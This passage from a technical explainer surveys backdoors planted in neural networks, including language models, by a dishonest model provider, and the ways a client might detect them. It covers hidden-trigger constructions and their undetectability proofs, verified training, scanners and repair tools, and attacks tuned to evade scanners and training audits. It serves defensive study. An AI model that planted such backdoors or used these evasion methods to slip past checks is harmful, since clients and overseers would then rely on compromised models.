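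$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2mn}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{2n}}$$

standard deviations. For a matrix with 256 rows and 784 columns, the average is about 200,700, the standard deviation is 634 and the shift is 256. A bank that flagged every matrix with a sum below the midpoint would catch about 58% of the backdoored models and wrongly accuse about 42% of the honest ones, for an advantage of 0.16.

An advantage of 0.16 is too small to prove that a provider put a backdoor in a single model. But it is not negligible, and a platform with 100 separately trained models from the same provider could average the sums and see a shift of four standard deviations. Averaging would not help against the Fourier backdoor, because every efficient test for it has negligible advantage. The statistical guarantee therefore rules out slow tests, which the 2022 proof does not, but it still allows a fast test that the 2022 proof excludes.

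### What the key is worth

A backdoor matters to the client only if the key lets its holder do something that others can't. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by *backdoor strength*. For their own construction, it compares how close together two parties can bring the network's outputs on two different inputs:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\text{smallest gap an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest gap the key holder ever has to accept}}.$$

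If the strength is 1 or less, the outsider does at least as well without the key. They prove that the strength of their backdoor grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, this is about $10^{27}$ divided by $\beta$. The proof assumes that lattice problems are hard, since an outsider with unlimited time could simply try every $z$.

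Unlike the signature and Fourier backdoors, which change the answer, this key lets someone change the input while keeping the answer the same. That doesn't help a refused applicant, whose altered application would be refused again. It could help someone who wants a system to treat two different things as the same, for example to get a false match from a system that compares images. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a harmless use, in which the trainer later reveals $z$ to prove that it made the model.

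The second constraint limits the danger further because it forbids compression after the first layer, and a classifier that turns hundreds of numbers into a yes or no has to compress somewhere after that layer. Collisions in such a classifier are also useless, since anyone can find two applications that both get a yes. The theorem therefore applies to networks that produce a long list of numbers describing each input, not to the bank's final decision.

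### What remains of the 2022 claim

Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the Fourier backdoor has strength below one, meaning that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder. They credit this point to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and don't include a proof, but a rough calculation supports it. Using the key changes $x$ by about 2 in each entry where the key is nonzero. If an outsider instead changes a single entry of $x$ by 1, the angle inside each cosine shifts by $2\pi$ times a normal random number, which scatters the angles around the circle. The new total is almost unrelated to the old one, so the label flips roughly half the time unless the training data covers the altered input. An outsider who can query the model therefore needs only a few attempts to flip an answer with a much smaller change than Snoogle's.

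Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues argued that planted triggers need far smaller changes to the input, about $d^{\epsilon}$ for some small $\epsilon$, than naturally occurring adversarial examples, which need about $\sqrt d$. This comparison fails for the Fourier construction, because small changes can also fool the honest network that the client would have accepted.

The proof of undetectability still holds. No efficient inspection can distinguish Snoogle's Fourier networks from honestly trained ones, which limits what a general-purpose backdoor scanner can do for a client. The key also keeps some commercial value, because it is one fixed change that works on practically every application the first time. A loan applicant usually can't query the bank's model repeatedly to find a flaw, so the applicant might still pay Snoogle for the key. But the 2022 result no longer supports the stronger reading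 that an undetectable backdoor made these particular networks much easier to attack than honestly trained ones. The signature backdoor does not have this problem, because nobody without the signing key can find its triggers.

### The experiment with clothing images

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their construction on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing. Each picture has 784 pixels, which the frozen first layer compressed into 256 numbers. They trained the rest of the network to produce an *embedding*, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. A linear classifier using the embedding labelled about 89% of the test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84% for linear models using the pixels directly. The three constraints therefore did not prevent the network from learning something useful.

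The basic trigger changes each pixel by just one brightness level, which a person would hardly see. The experimenters therefore scaled it up. They also had to make the pictures greyer to keep the altered pixels within range, and this lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. The embedding of an ankle boot picture was then much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't test the guarantees. For this network, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the distance bound is nearly useless. The formula for strength gives about $8.4/448$, or 0.02, even before allowing for distortion in the later layers. That is a lower bound with unknown constants, so the real strength may be far higher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at this size. The experimenters leave the exact distance for their settings to future work.

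Bogdanov and colleagues measured the backdoor's strength separately, on single random matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows. The planted vector gave outputs of length about $10^{-10}$, while the best of three simple search methods reached 0.03 to 0.13. This suggests that having the key makes the outputs around a billion times shorter. But a planted vector this good is far better than the theorem allows for, and the backdoored matrices are no longer statistically close to honest ones. They think it plausible, but have not proved, that efficient tests would still fail to tell the two apart. The guarantee would then be computational again.

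### Pre-trained image classifiers

Unlike the work above, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) addresses ordinary pre-trained image classifiers of the kind a client would download from a public repository, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. It again uses the sparse PCA problem, proving that telling a backdoored model from a clean reference model is at least as hard as detecting a sparse direction of extra variance in normally distributed data, even for someone who can read every weight.

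The choice of reference makes the proof possible. Honest weights have a known distribution for random Fourier features but not for a finished ResNet, whose weights come out of a long training run that nobody can describe by a formula. Choudhary and colleagues therefore create a reference by adding random normal noise to some of the clean classifier's weights. If the classifier's answers are clear-cut enough, the noise changes none of them, so the noisy model is as clean as the original. They argue that a fair detector must not reject it. Since a backdoored model is hard to tell from this noisy clean one, a fair detector can't reliably reject the backdoored model either.

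A client need not accept that argument. Honest providers don't usually finish by adding noise to the weights, so the noisy model is not what honest training would have delivered. The theorem does not cover two checks that a client might be able to make. If the client could recognise the noise, it could refuse every model that had it, whether or not the model contained a backdoor. This would reject some harmless models, but only from providers who had done something unusual. If the client could get the original classifier from a trusted source, it could also compare the two files directly.

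The experiments covered all nine combinations of three architectures and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label 99.5% of the time for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, had an average advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. That is poor, but three detectors are weak evidence about all the others, so conclusions about those have to rest on the theorem. Further training on clean data reduced the attack's success in some combinations but not others.

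Accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the theorem. If the noise alone changes no answers, the noisy reference model is as accurate as the original, and an ordinary accuracy test would easily distinguish it from a backdoored model that is 8 points worse. If the noise causes part of the loss, the reference no longer gives the same answers as the original, which weakens the argument that it must count as clean. The drop doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a detector's advantage tends to zero as the layers grow. But it does suggest that at present sizes, accuracy is a useful check for a client who knows what level to expect. A client with no honest model to compare against may not notice the drop.

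*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* instead hides a backdoor with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of similar size that compute the same function. This approach applies to a much wider range of networks, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that it is far from practical and that the honest models must contain scrambled circuits too.

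| Model class | Assumption | Kind of undetectability | What is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, one hidden layer | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard | Every efficient test has negligible advantage | The hidden layer is never trained, and outsiders can fool the model without the key |
| Random ReLU units, one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard | No efficient test can tell the models apart | The network only compares an average with a threshold |
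| Deep networks with a frozen, compressing first layer | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems are hard for its strength | Every test, however slow, has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ | Good hiding needs extreme compression, and later layers may not compress |
| Pre-trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA is hard | Efficient tests have an advantage that tends to zero, compared with a clean model plus noise | Honest providers don't add the noise, and accuracy drops measurably |
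| Obfuscated networks | Secure indistinguishability obfuscation exists | No efficient test can tell the models apart, compared with honest models that are also obfuscated | Honest trainers would have to obfuscate too, at enormous cost |

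## Verifying how the model was trained

A bank that can't find a backdoor in finished weights can still try to stop Snoogle from inserting one during training. The two sides agree on a training procedure in advance, and Snoogle has to prove that it followed the procedure. The bank's part has five steps, and skipping any of them leaves Snoogle a way to insert a backdoor.

1. *Fix the algorithm.* The bank and Snoogle write down the training program, including the architecture. Otherwise Snoogle can truthfully prove that it ran a program that adds a signature check.
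2. *Fix the data.* Snoogle publishes a *commitment* to the training set, a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different data. Without one, it can slip in mislabelled examples and still prove that it ran the right program.
3. *Fix the randomness.* Otherwise Snoogle can hide a backdoor in the random starting weights.
4. *Obtain a proof of the run.* Without it, the first three steps are only promises.
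5. *Check the proof against the delivered file.* Otherwise Snoogle can train one model honestly and deliver another.

Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* that a dishonest training service can pass every efficient test in which a customer submits datasets and examines the models that come back. The bank therefore can't rely on sending Snoogle small trial jobs in place of the fourth step. The dishonest service's program looks for a valid digital signature inside the submitted dataset and trains honestly unless it finds one. In their version, the signature makes the service leak private training data, but the same mechanism could trigger other misbehaviour.

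### Why the right program is not enough

A training program takes the data $D$ and a list of random numbers $r$, and returns the weights $\theta = \text{Train}(D, r)$. If the client has fixed only the program and the data, a proof of the run establishes that

$$\text{there is some } r \text{ for which } \theta = \text{Train}(D, r).$$

This is true even of the backdoored Fourier classifier, because Snoogle plants that backdoor through $r$ alone, and publishing $r$ doesn't expose it. The client needs to know where $r$ came from, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three ways to arrange that.

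The simplest option is for the bank to supply $r$ as part of the input. The bank should send $r$ only after Snoogle has committed to the program and the data, so that Snoogle can't tailor either to it. This takes the bank almost no effort. But the bank then knows part of the model, which is a problem if Snoogle wants to keep the weights private. A regulator also can't tell whether the bank rigged $r$.

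Alternatively, the trainer can prove that it sampled the numbers correctly. Bell and colleagues built a protocol that does this for the random noise some trainers add to a model to protect the privacy of the people in its training data. The trainer and the verifier generate each number together, and the protocol outputs a cryptographic commitment to it, so the trainer can't choose the number and the verifier can't see it. Generating a normally distributed number with standard deviation 1 took 0.15 milliseconds on a laptop. At that rate, generating the 784,000 hidden weights of a Fourier network with 784 inputs and 1,000 units would take about two minutes, and a billion weights would take 42 hours.

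The third option is for several servers to flip coins jointly. Each server picks a random string of bits and publishes a commitment to it. After all the commitments are published, the servers reveal their strings, and each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of servers have a 1 in that position. One honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others must commit before they see its string and so can't choose theirs to control the result. A server can still withhold its string if the result is unfavourable, so the rules have to penalise withholding.

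### How a short proof can cover a long computation

The bank could check Snoogle's run by repeating it, but that would take as much computation as training the model. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power asks a powerful prover random questions that a dishonest one is very unlikely to answer consistently.

Many proofs about neural networks use the *sumcheck* protocol. Suppose that Snoogle claims that a polynomial $g$ in $n$ variables, summed over all $2^n$ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1, gives $v$. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and training consists largely of matrix products. All arithmetic is on whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$. The protocol goes as follows:

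1. Snoogle sends a polynomial $g_1(X)$, which is supposed to be the sum with the first variable left open and every other variable summed over 0 and 1.
2. The bank checks that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = v$. It then picks a random number $r_1$ and sends it to Snoogle.
3. Snoogle now has to prove that the sum with the first variable set to $r_1$ equals $g_1(r_1)$. This sum has half as many terms, and the two sides repeat the process.
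4. After $n$ rounds, the bank only has to check the value of $g$ at one random point.

If $v$ is wrong, the correct polynomial would fail the bank's first check, so Snoogle has to send an incorrect one. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree on at most $d$ of the $p$ possible values, so a random $r_1$ leaves Snoogle with another false claim to defend, except with probability at most $d/p$. Over all $n$ rounds, the bank accepts the wrong $v$ with probability at most $nd/p$. For a sum of a billion terms, $n$ is about 30, so with $d = 2$ and $p$ near $2^{61}$ this bound is about 3 in $10^{17}$.

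A complete proof chains many such claims together. Snoogle commits to the data, the weights and the intermediate results, and opens the commitments only at the points needed to answer the random questions. For operations that are awkward to write as polynomials, the proof uses a public table of allowed input and output pairs.

A *zk-SNARK* packages such a proof as a single short message. Snoogle computes the "random questions" by hashing the proof so far, so the bank doesn't have to be online to ask them. The "zk" stands for zero-knowledge, which means the proof reveals nothing about the data or weights except that the claim is true. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds.

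*Two-party computation* suits a client whose training data is secret. The bank splits each number in its data into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, keeps one part and sends Snoogle the other. To add two numbers, each side adds its own parts. To multiply them, the two sides must exchange messages. Stronger versions attach check values that expose any tampering. Vafa explains that the provider then can't depart from the agreed protocol and learns nothing about the client's data. However, the bank must participate throughout the training, and its work grows with the length of the run, even though it hired Snoogle to avoid that work.

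### What proofs of training cost

In Xia and colleagues' survey, the largest model with a proof of its training steps has 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA, the system that produced the proof, took between 122 and 249 seconds to prove one step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on a data-centre graphics processor, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove, compared with about 40 minutes to run.

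VeriLoRA also covers only *low-rank adaptation*, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. If Snoogle supplied the original weights, they could already contain a backdoor, and a bank would still receive a valid proof.

Proofs that cover all of a network's weights exist only for much smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes per training iteration for VGG-11, a modest image classifier. At that speed, 10,000 iterations would take more than 100 days. Much of the time and memory goes to handling the large number of intermediate values. Proving a single low-rank step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. The proofs also use arithmetic modulo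 a prime, which is slow on chips designed for low-precision numbers.

Some systems need less computation because they prove something easier. Liang and colleagues prove a committed model's score on examples that an auditor picks after the commitment. The parts of this proof that they benchmarked took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, regardless of how long it was trained. They state that the proof does not cover the training process. For the bank, the proof amounts to an accuracy test, which a backdoored model passes if its trigger is rare.

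Bell and colleagues verify training on *convex* problems, in which the loss has a single valley, so any point where the gradient is zero is a best solution. A verifier can check that the gradient is nearly zero at the final weights without following the training steps. Even so, verifying a logistic regression on 60,000 images of handwritten digits took about three hours on a laptop, while training it took less than 20 seconds on a graphics processor. Most of the verification time goes to keeping the data and model secret. A bank that has both can compute the gradient itself in one pass through the data. This check would work for the output weights of a Fourier classifier, but the backdoor is in the random hidden weights, which no gradient condition determines.

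Xia and colleagues describe two cheaper ways to verify training. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of what ran there, but the client must trust the chip maker. The client can also hire several providers to do the same training and investigate any disagreement, which works if at least one of them is honest.

### Recording every step and replaying a few

*Training Witnesses* proposes a system with much lower overhead that records every training step but checks only a random sample. The three parties are the trainer, a prover program that runs on the trainer's machines, and an honest verifier that has a copy of the initial weights. The prover may collude with the trainer, except for a sealed component that the trainer supposedly can't alter.

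At each step, the prover records:

- a hash of the batch of training data;
- a hash of the optimiser's internal state, such as its running averages, before and after the step;
- a short *sketch* of the weights before and after the step.

Each record also includes a hash of the previous record and a signature made with a key that the system uses only once. If someone changed an old record, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next record.

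The prover learns whether it must replay a step only after recording that step. A hash of the record determines whether the step is selected, and in the experiments 1% of steps were. For a selected step, the prover reruns the agreed program from the same starting point and compares the results with the record.

To compute the sketch, the prover multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix $Q$ with $l$ columns and hashes the result. A forger who wants to change a row of weights by $\delta$ without changing the sketch needs $\delta Q = 0$. Any $l$ rows of $Q$ are linearly independent, so $\delta$ must alter at least $l+1$ weights. A replay also checks whether one randomly chosen weight matches exactly, and this check is more likely to detect a forgery that alters more weights.

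A forger therefore has to avoid the replays, find a change that both the sketch and the spot check miss, break a hash or signature, or tamper with the sealed component. If each false step is caught with probability $c$, then $k$ false steps all go undetected with probability $(1-c)^k$. With 1% of steps replayed, $c$ is at most 0.01, so 300 false steps would all go undetected at least about 5% of the time. Poisoning usually takes many steps. In the experiments, the system almost always caught substituted or added training data in the amounts that earlier work had found necessary for an effective attack.

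But Snoogle could insert a backdoor without poisoning anything, by training honestly and then overwriting the weights with backdoored ones in a single false step. The chance of catching this that the theorem guarantees is at most 1%, and less if the change also evades the sketch. The bank could insist on replaying the final step, but Snoogle could then cheat earlier and use a backdoor that survives further training. To have a 95% chance of catching one false step at an unknown moment, the bank would need to replay 95% of the steps.

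The system also assumes that a verifier who inspects the initial weights would find any information the trainer hid in them. The Fourier backdoor violates this assumption. The records include the random seeds, but the protocol doesn't check how the trainer chose them. The bank can easily fix this by generating the initial weights and seeds itself.

The sealed component is harder to secure. In theory, a cryptographic proof could verify it. The working version instead runs a scrambled program on the trainer's own computer because this is faster, and it assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program. The AI coding agent Kimi K3 tried for eight hours to forge a record and failed, but the system has not had a full professional security audit.

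These guarantees are weaker, but the overhead is low enough for everyday use. Training a language model with 2.02 billion parameters on two processors took at most 1.19 times the usual time and 1.11 times the usual memory.

### Sharing the training among many trainers

A single dishonest step matters less if honest training afterwards can undo it. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) study an owner who assigns training steps one at a time to a pool of trainers. Each step goes to a malicious trainer with probability $p$ and to an honest one with probability $q = 1 - p$. A malicious trainer can plant a backdoor by poisoning its batch of data.

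They model the contest as a *Markov chain*, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The attackers need $\tau$ malicious steps to make the backdoor work. It then stops working after $\pi + 1$ honest steps in a row, and any malicious step in between restores it to full strength. The average time that a working backdoor lasts is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1 - q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}.$$

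How quickly the backdoor returns depends on how an honest step affects an unfinished attack. If honest steps leave the attackers' progress intact, the average wait is $1/p$ steps. If one honest step erases all their progress, the average wait is $1/p^\tau$ steps. In the long run, the fraction of time the backdoor works is $\mu_A$ divided by the sum of $\mu_A$ and the average wait.

For example, suppose half the trainers are malicious, $\tau = 10$ and $\pi = 5$. The backdoor lasts 126 steps on average, and the wait is either 2 or 1,024 steps. The backdoor therefore works between 11% and 98% of the time, so honest training alone is a poor defence.

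The owner therefore also audits each step with probability $v$. An audit recognises a malicious step with probability $d$, which reduces the attackers' effective probability of success at each step to $p(1 - vd)$. With $v = 0.1$ and $d = 0.9$, this lowers a probability of 0.5 only to 0.455. Penalising trainers who are caught has a larger effect. Each time an audit catches a trainer, the owner cuts that trainer's weight in the selection by 20%. As the catches accumulate, honest trainers are selected for more of the steps, and in the mathematical model the attackers' chance of success tends to zero.

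Seddik and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated trainers, half of them malicious, who trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps. The malicious trainers tried to make the classifier mislabel images containing a small patch. Audits reduced their success rate on such images from 99.5% to 7.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 80%. The audits added 2.76% to the running time. However, the researchers simulated the auditor, giving it the 90% detection rate of an earlier system, and they tested only one network, one dataset and one type of attack.

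The results also depend on attackers not knowing when training will end. An attacker who knew could poison the last few steps, leaving no time for honest training to undo the damage. The end point may be hard to keep secret, because the trainers see the training recipe, and many recipes shrink the step size towards the end.

The model also assumes that honest training gradually removes the backdoor. If gradient descent can't change a signature check, its $\pi$ is infinite and honest training never removes it. A trainer who writes such a check into the weights in a single step escapes the audit 91% of the time. A bank that has hired only Snoogle also has no honest trainers in the pool.

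### False data and bought expertise

Even a proof that every training step was done correctly doesn't show that the training data is accurate. If Snoogle supplies the data, it can commit to a set that includes images of stop signs with stickers on them, mislabelled as speed limit signs, and then train on that set exactly as agreed. Vafa points out that secure computation has the same limit, because it forces the parties to follow the program but not to enter accurate data.

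The bank can avoid this by supplying the data itself, provided that nobody has tampered with its records. If the data has to stay with Snoogle, the commitment at least prevents Snoogle from later changing its account of which data it used. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider first proves that the committed model came from the committed data, and auditors can later request proofs about particular properties of the model or the data. Auditors still have to know which properties to ask about, and finding poisoned examples in a large dataset is a separate problem.

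Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think the more serious problem is a client who buys expertise, and they leave that case to future work. A proof shows that a training run matched a specification, which someone has to write. If the bank hired Snoogle because it doesn't know how to design a loan classifier, Snoogle writes the specification and can put the backdoor in it. *Training Witnesses* requires the trainer to use the same training program throughout, but not to show it to the verifier, so a bank that relied on this method would have to demand the program separately.

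A partial solution is for the bank to buy an architecture and a training program from Snoogle instead of a trained model. Snoogle would develop them, an independent expert would review them, and the bank would pay for a verified training run that uses the bank's own random numbers. Reading a training program is far easier than interpreting millions of weights. But the reviewer would have to account for every unexplained constant in the program, because the verification key for a signature backdoor can be as short as 32 bytes.

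## Scanning and repairing a delivered model with practical tools

A client that has only a finished model can't verify how Snoogle trained it. It can still run a *scanner*, a program that looks for traces of known kinds of backdoor, and a *repair tool*, which is meant to disable any backdoor while keeping the model accurate. No efficient scanner can find every backdoor, since none can distinguish weights with the Fourier backdoor from honestly trained weights. But attackers don't always use the best method, and these tools catch many simpler backdoors.

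Most of the tools are for image classifiers. Researchers usually test them on attacks like BadNets, which add mislabeled pictures containing a trigger to the training set. The false label is the *target class*, and the *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to that class.

### What the tools measure

Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. It represents a trigger as a pattern $u$ and a mask $m$ that marks the pixels to replace:

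$$\tilde x = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot u,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each class in turn, it searches for the smallest mask that sends clean pictures of the other classes to that class. In an honest model, turning any picture into a "ship" takes a large patch. If a small sticker is enough for one class but not for the others, the scanner flags the model.

The formula assumes what the trigger looks like. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 classifiers with triggers that worked on images from every class except the target. Neural Cleanse caught 97% of the classifiers with a BadNets patch, but only 37% of those whose trigger slightly altered a single pixel. It also flagged 43% of the clean classifiers. Later scanners such as FeatureRE and UNICORN also search for triggers among the network's internal values.

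A *meta-classifier* learns from examples instead. The defender trains many networks, some with backdoors, and trains the meta-classifier to tell the backdoored networks from the clean ones. It may miss any type of trigger that was not among the examples, and preparing one for CIFAR-10 took 32 hours in the same tests.

*Spectral tests* examine the training data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 2018 finding by Tran and colleagues that, inside a poisoned network, triggered pictures produce different activations (outputs of the internal units) from honest pictures with the same label. A defender can find the direction in which the activations of one class vary most, remove the pictures that lie far out along it, and train again. But Snoogle may not hand over its training set, and if it does hand one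 over, it could be a clean set that Snoogle never used.

Repair tools also rely on assumptions about how the backdoor works. Fine-Pruning removes units that are mostly inactive on clean images, assuming the backdoor uses separate units, and then briefly trains the network further. In the 2022 tests, the BadNets patch still worked about 90% of the time after Fine-Pruning, perhaps because the backdoor shared units with ordinary classification. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and then trains the original to imitate the copy's activations.

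### A worked example: the largest margin

Wang and colleagues' own scanner makes no guess about the trigger's shape. A network computes a score $g_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and answers with the class that scores highest. The *margin* of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. The scanner works as follows:

1. For each class $c$, search for the input that maximises $g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)$. Start from 30 images of random noise, improve each by gradient ascent, and record the largest margin found as $r_c$.
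2. Set aside the largest of these values, $r_{\max}$, and fit a probability distribution $H_0$ to the other $K-1$, where $K$ is the number of classes.
3. Compute $p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$, the chance that the largest of $K-1$ ordinary margins would exceed $r_{\max}$.
4. If $p$ is below 0.05, flag the model and name the class with the largest margin as the target.

For example, suppose there are ten classes. If $r_{\max}$ lies above 99% of the fitted distribution, $p$ is $1-0.99^9$, or 0.086, and the model passes. If it lies above 99.9%, $p$ is 0.009 and the scanner flags the model.

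The target class should stand out because poisoning repeats one trigger in many pictures, whereas pictures of ships differ from each other. The network therefore learns the trigger too well. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose that the scores are linear in the input and that training gives every example a margin of at least $\tau$. Let $x_s$ be a picture of class $s$, $v$ the trigger and $t$ the target. Then

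$$g_s(x_s) - g_t(x_s) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad g_t(x_s+v) - g_s(x_s+v) \ge \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $g_t(v) - g_s(v) \ge 2\tau$. The trigger needs twice the strength because it has to cancel the picture's original margin and then create one in the opposite direction. Real networks aren't linear, so this is a reason to expect a large margin but not a proof.

The matching repair puts an upper limit on the activation of every unit after the first layer. If $z_l$ lists the limits for layer $l$, the tool looks for the lowest limits that still leave the classifier accurate on a few clean examples:

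$$\min_{z_2,\dots,z_L} \sum_{l=2}^{L} \|z_l\|_2 \quad\text{subject to at least 95\% accuracy.}$$

The method starts with limits too high to have any effect and lowers them by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's scores on clean images. It does not change the model's weights.

In 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, the scanner flagged 91.3% of backdoored classifiers. It also flagged 11.3% of clean ones, about twice the intended 5%, partly because ten classes leave only nine margins to fit. With 20 clean pictures per class, the activation limits cut the success of a BadNets patch from 99.9% to 1.8% and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. They had almost no effect on a faint chessboard pattern across the whole picture, because it raises activations only slightly above normal. The scanner flagged most models with this pattern, so a client may detect a backdoor and still have no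 way to repair it.

The bank could not use this scanner on its loan classifier, because with only two labels, setting aside the larger margin leaves a single number, which is not enough to fit a distribution. The tax authority would risk false alarms. Wang and colleagues found that models without backdoors trigger them when one class has far more training examples than the others, and honest tax filings presumably far outnumber fraudulent ones.

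### How well researchers have tested the tools

The survey *SoK* drew its papers mainly from nine security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, which is what the bank needs. But over 73% of the papers used MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs), and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 5% reported running times. *SoK* says in its introduction that researchers almost never test a defence against attackers who know about it, although by its own count 58% of the papers consider such an attacker.

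The survey team ran about 15 of the defences against five attacks, using four architectures and three datasets. The experiments took more than 170 days of computing. NAD's results worsened as the datasets got harder. On MNIST, it cut attack success to about 10–18% and kept accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, it was the best defence overall but left attack success at around 25%. On ImageNet-1K, it ruined the classifier's accuracy.

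Metasift was the only defence tested that combined low attack success with good accuracy on ImageNet-1K across all architectures, but it screens the data before training, so it can't help a client who receives a finished model. The three scanners tested, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks, which leave every training label correct.

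All these tests used each tool's default settings, and the team acknowledges that tuning would probably have improved several results. But the bank would find tuning difficult because it doesn't know which attack it faces.

### Attackers who know the tool

Snoogle can run a public scanner before delivery and adjust the model until it passes. Wang and colleagues tried this against their own scanner by adding a term to the training loss that penalized a large margin in the target class. When the penalty was strong enough, the scanner missed the backdoor, but the attack also became less reliable. The activation limits still cut attack success to 2.3%.

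They then improved the attack by also raising the margins of the other classes, so that the target no longer stood out. The resulting model passed the test with a $p$ of 0.34. Its backdoor worked 96% of the time, and its accuracy on clean pictures was about 89%, compared with about 91% for an ordinary attack. One pass through the training data took nearly 11 hours, which would do little to deter a company that sells computing time.

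*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a tool that flags suspicious inputs to a language model instead of scanning the model itself. It checks how often the model accepts text proposed by a smaller "draft" model. The designers tested it against backdoors trained to evade it, including some that took the exact draft model into account. Backdoors trained strongly for evasion stopped working. With weaker evasion training, one backdoor still worked fully, but the tool ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a clean one about 92% of the time. These results are encouraging, but Wang and colleagues' first attack seemed to show a similar trade-off between evasion and effectiveness, and their second attack largely removed it. An independent attacker might do the same here.

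Older successes may also reflect attackers who weren't trying to hide their backdoors in the weights. According to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), every backdoor changes the weights, yet attackers who control training have paid little attention to defences that inspect them. Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor is hidden in the weights, and three scanners had an average advantage of only 0.12 against it. *TED-LaST* (2025) notes that attackers who don't control training, and can change only examples and labels, also try to evade defences.

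### Backdoors learned from poisoned examples

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a client with enough examples can reconstruct any backdoor that a model learned only from false labels.

The proof concerns the *verifier*, a function $V$ with $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ if it isn't. A backdoor is *poisoning-based* if information about $V$ enters training only through the labels of randomly drawn examples. The attacker may choose the distribution of the examples and run the training. But the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers must not depend on $V$, and the examples must come from the same distribution on which the backdoor later operates.

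The attacker would like a rule that training can install but that no efficient defender can work out, even approximately, from a reasonable number of labelled examples. Kaneko shows that no such rule exists:

1. Let $S$ be the attacker's labelled examples and $\text{Train}(S)$ the resulting model.
2. If the backdoor works, the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on almost nothing else.
3. Running the model and checking whether it misbehaves is therefore an accurate test of whether an input is a trigger.
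4. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain an equally accurate test.

Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if the backdoor in model $M$ fires on $x$. The defender's test is $h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),x)$. If the backdoor misses at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the test is wrong with probability at most $\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1)$. So if a rule is too hard to learn from examples, poisoning can't install it.

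Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule used a secret list of weights $w$:

$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024 \ge 512.$$

In the easy version, $w$ picked out one secret position, so the rule depended only on whether the number there was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models followed the rule on 86% to 94% of new inputs. Defenders trained on equally many examples recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy, so keeping $w$ secret was not enough to protect the rule. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The models memorised many of their training examples, but on new inputs both attacker and defender did no better than guessing.

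Three published attacks on language models gave similar results. They used sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, and the defender's accuracy was always within two percentage points of the attacker's.

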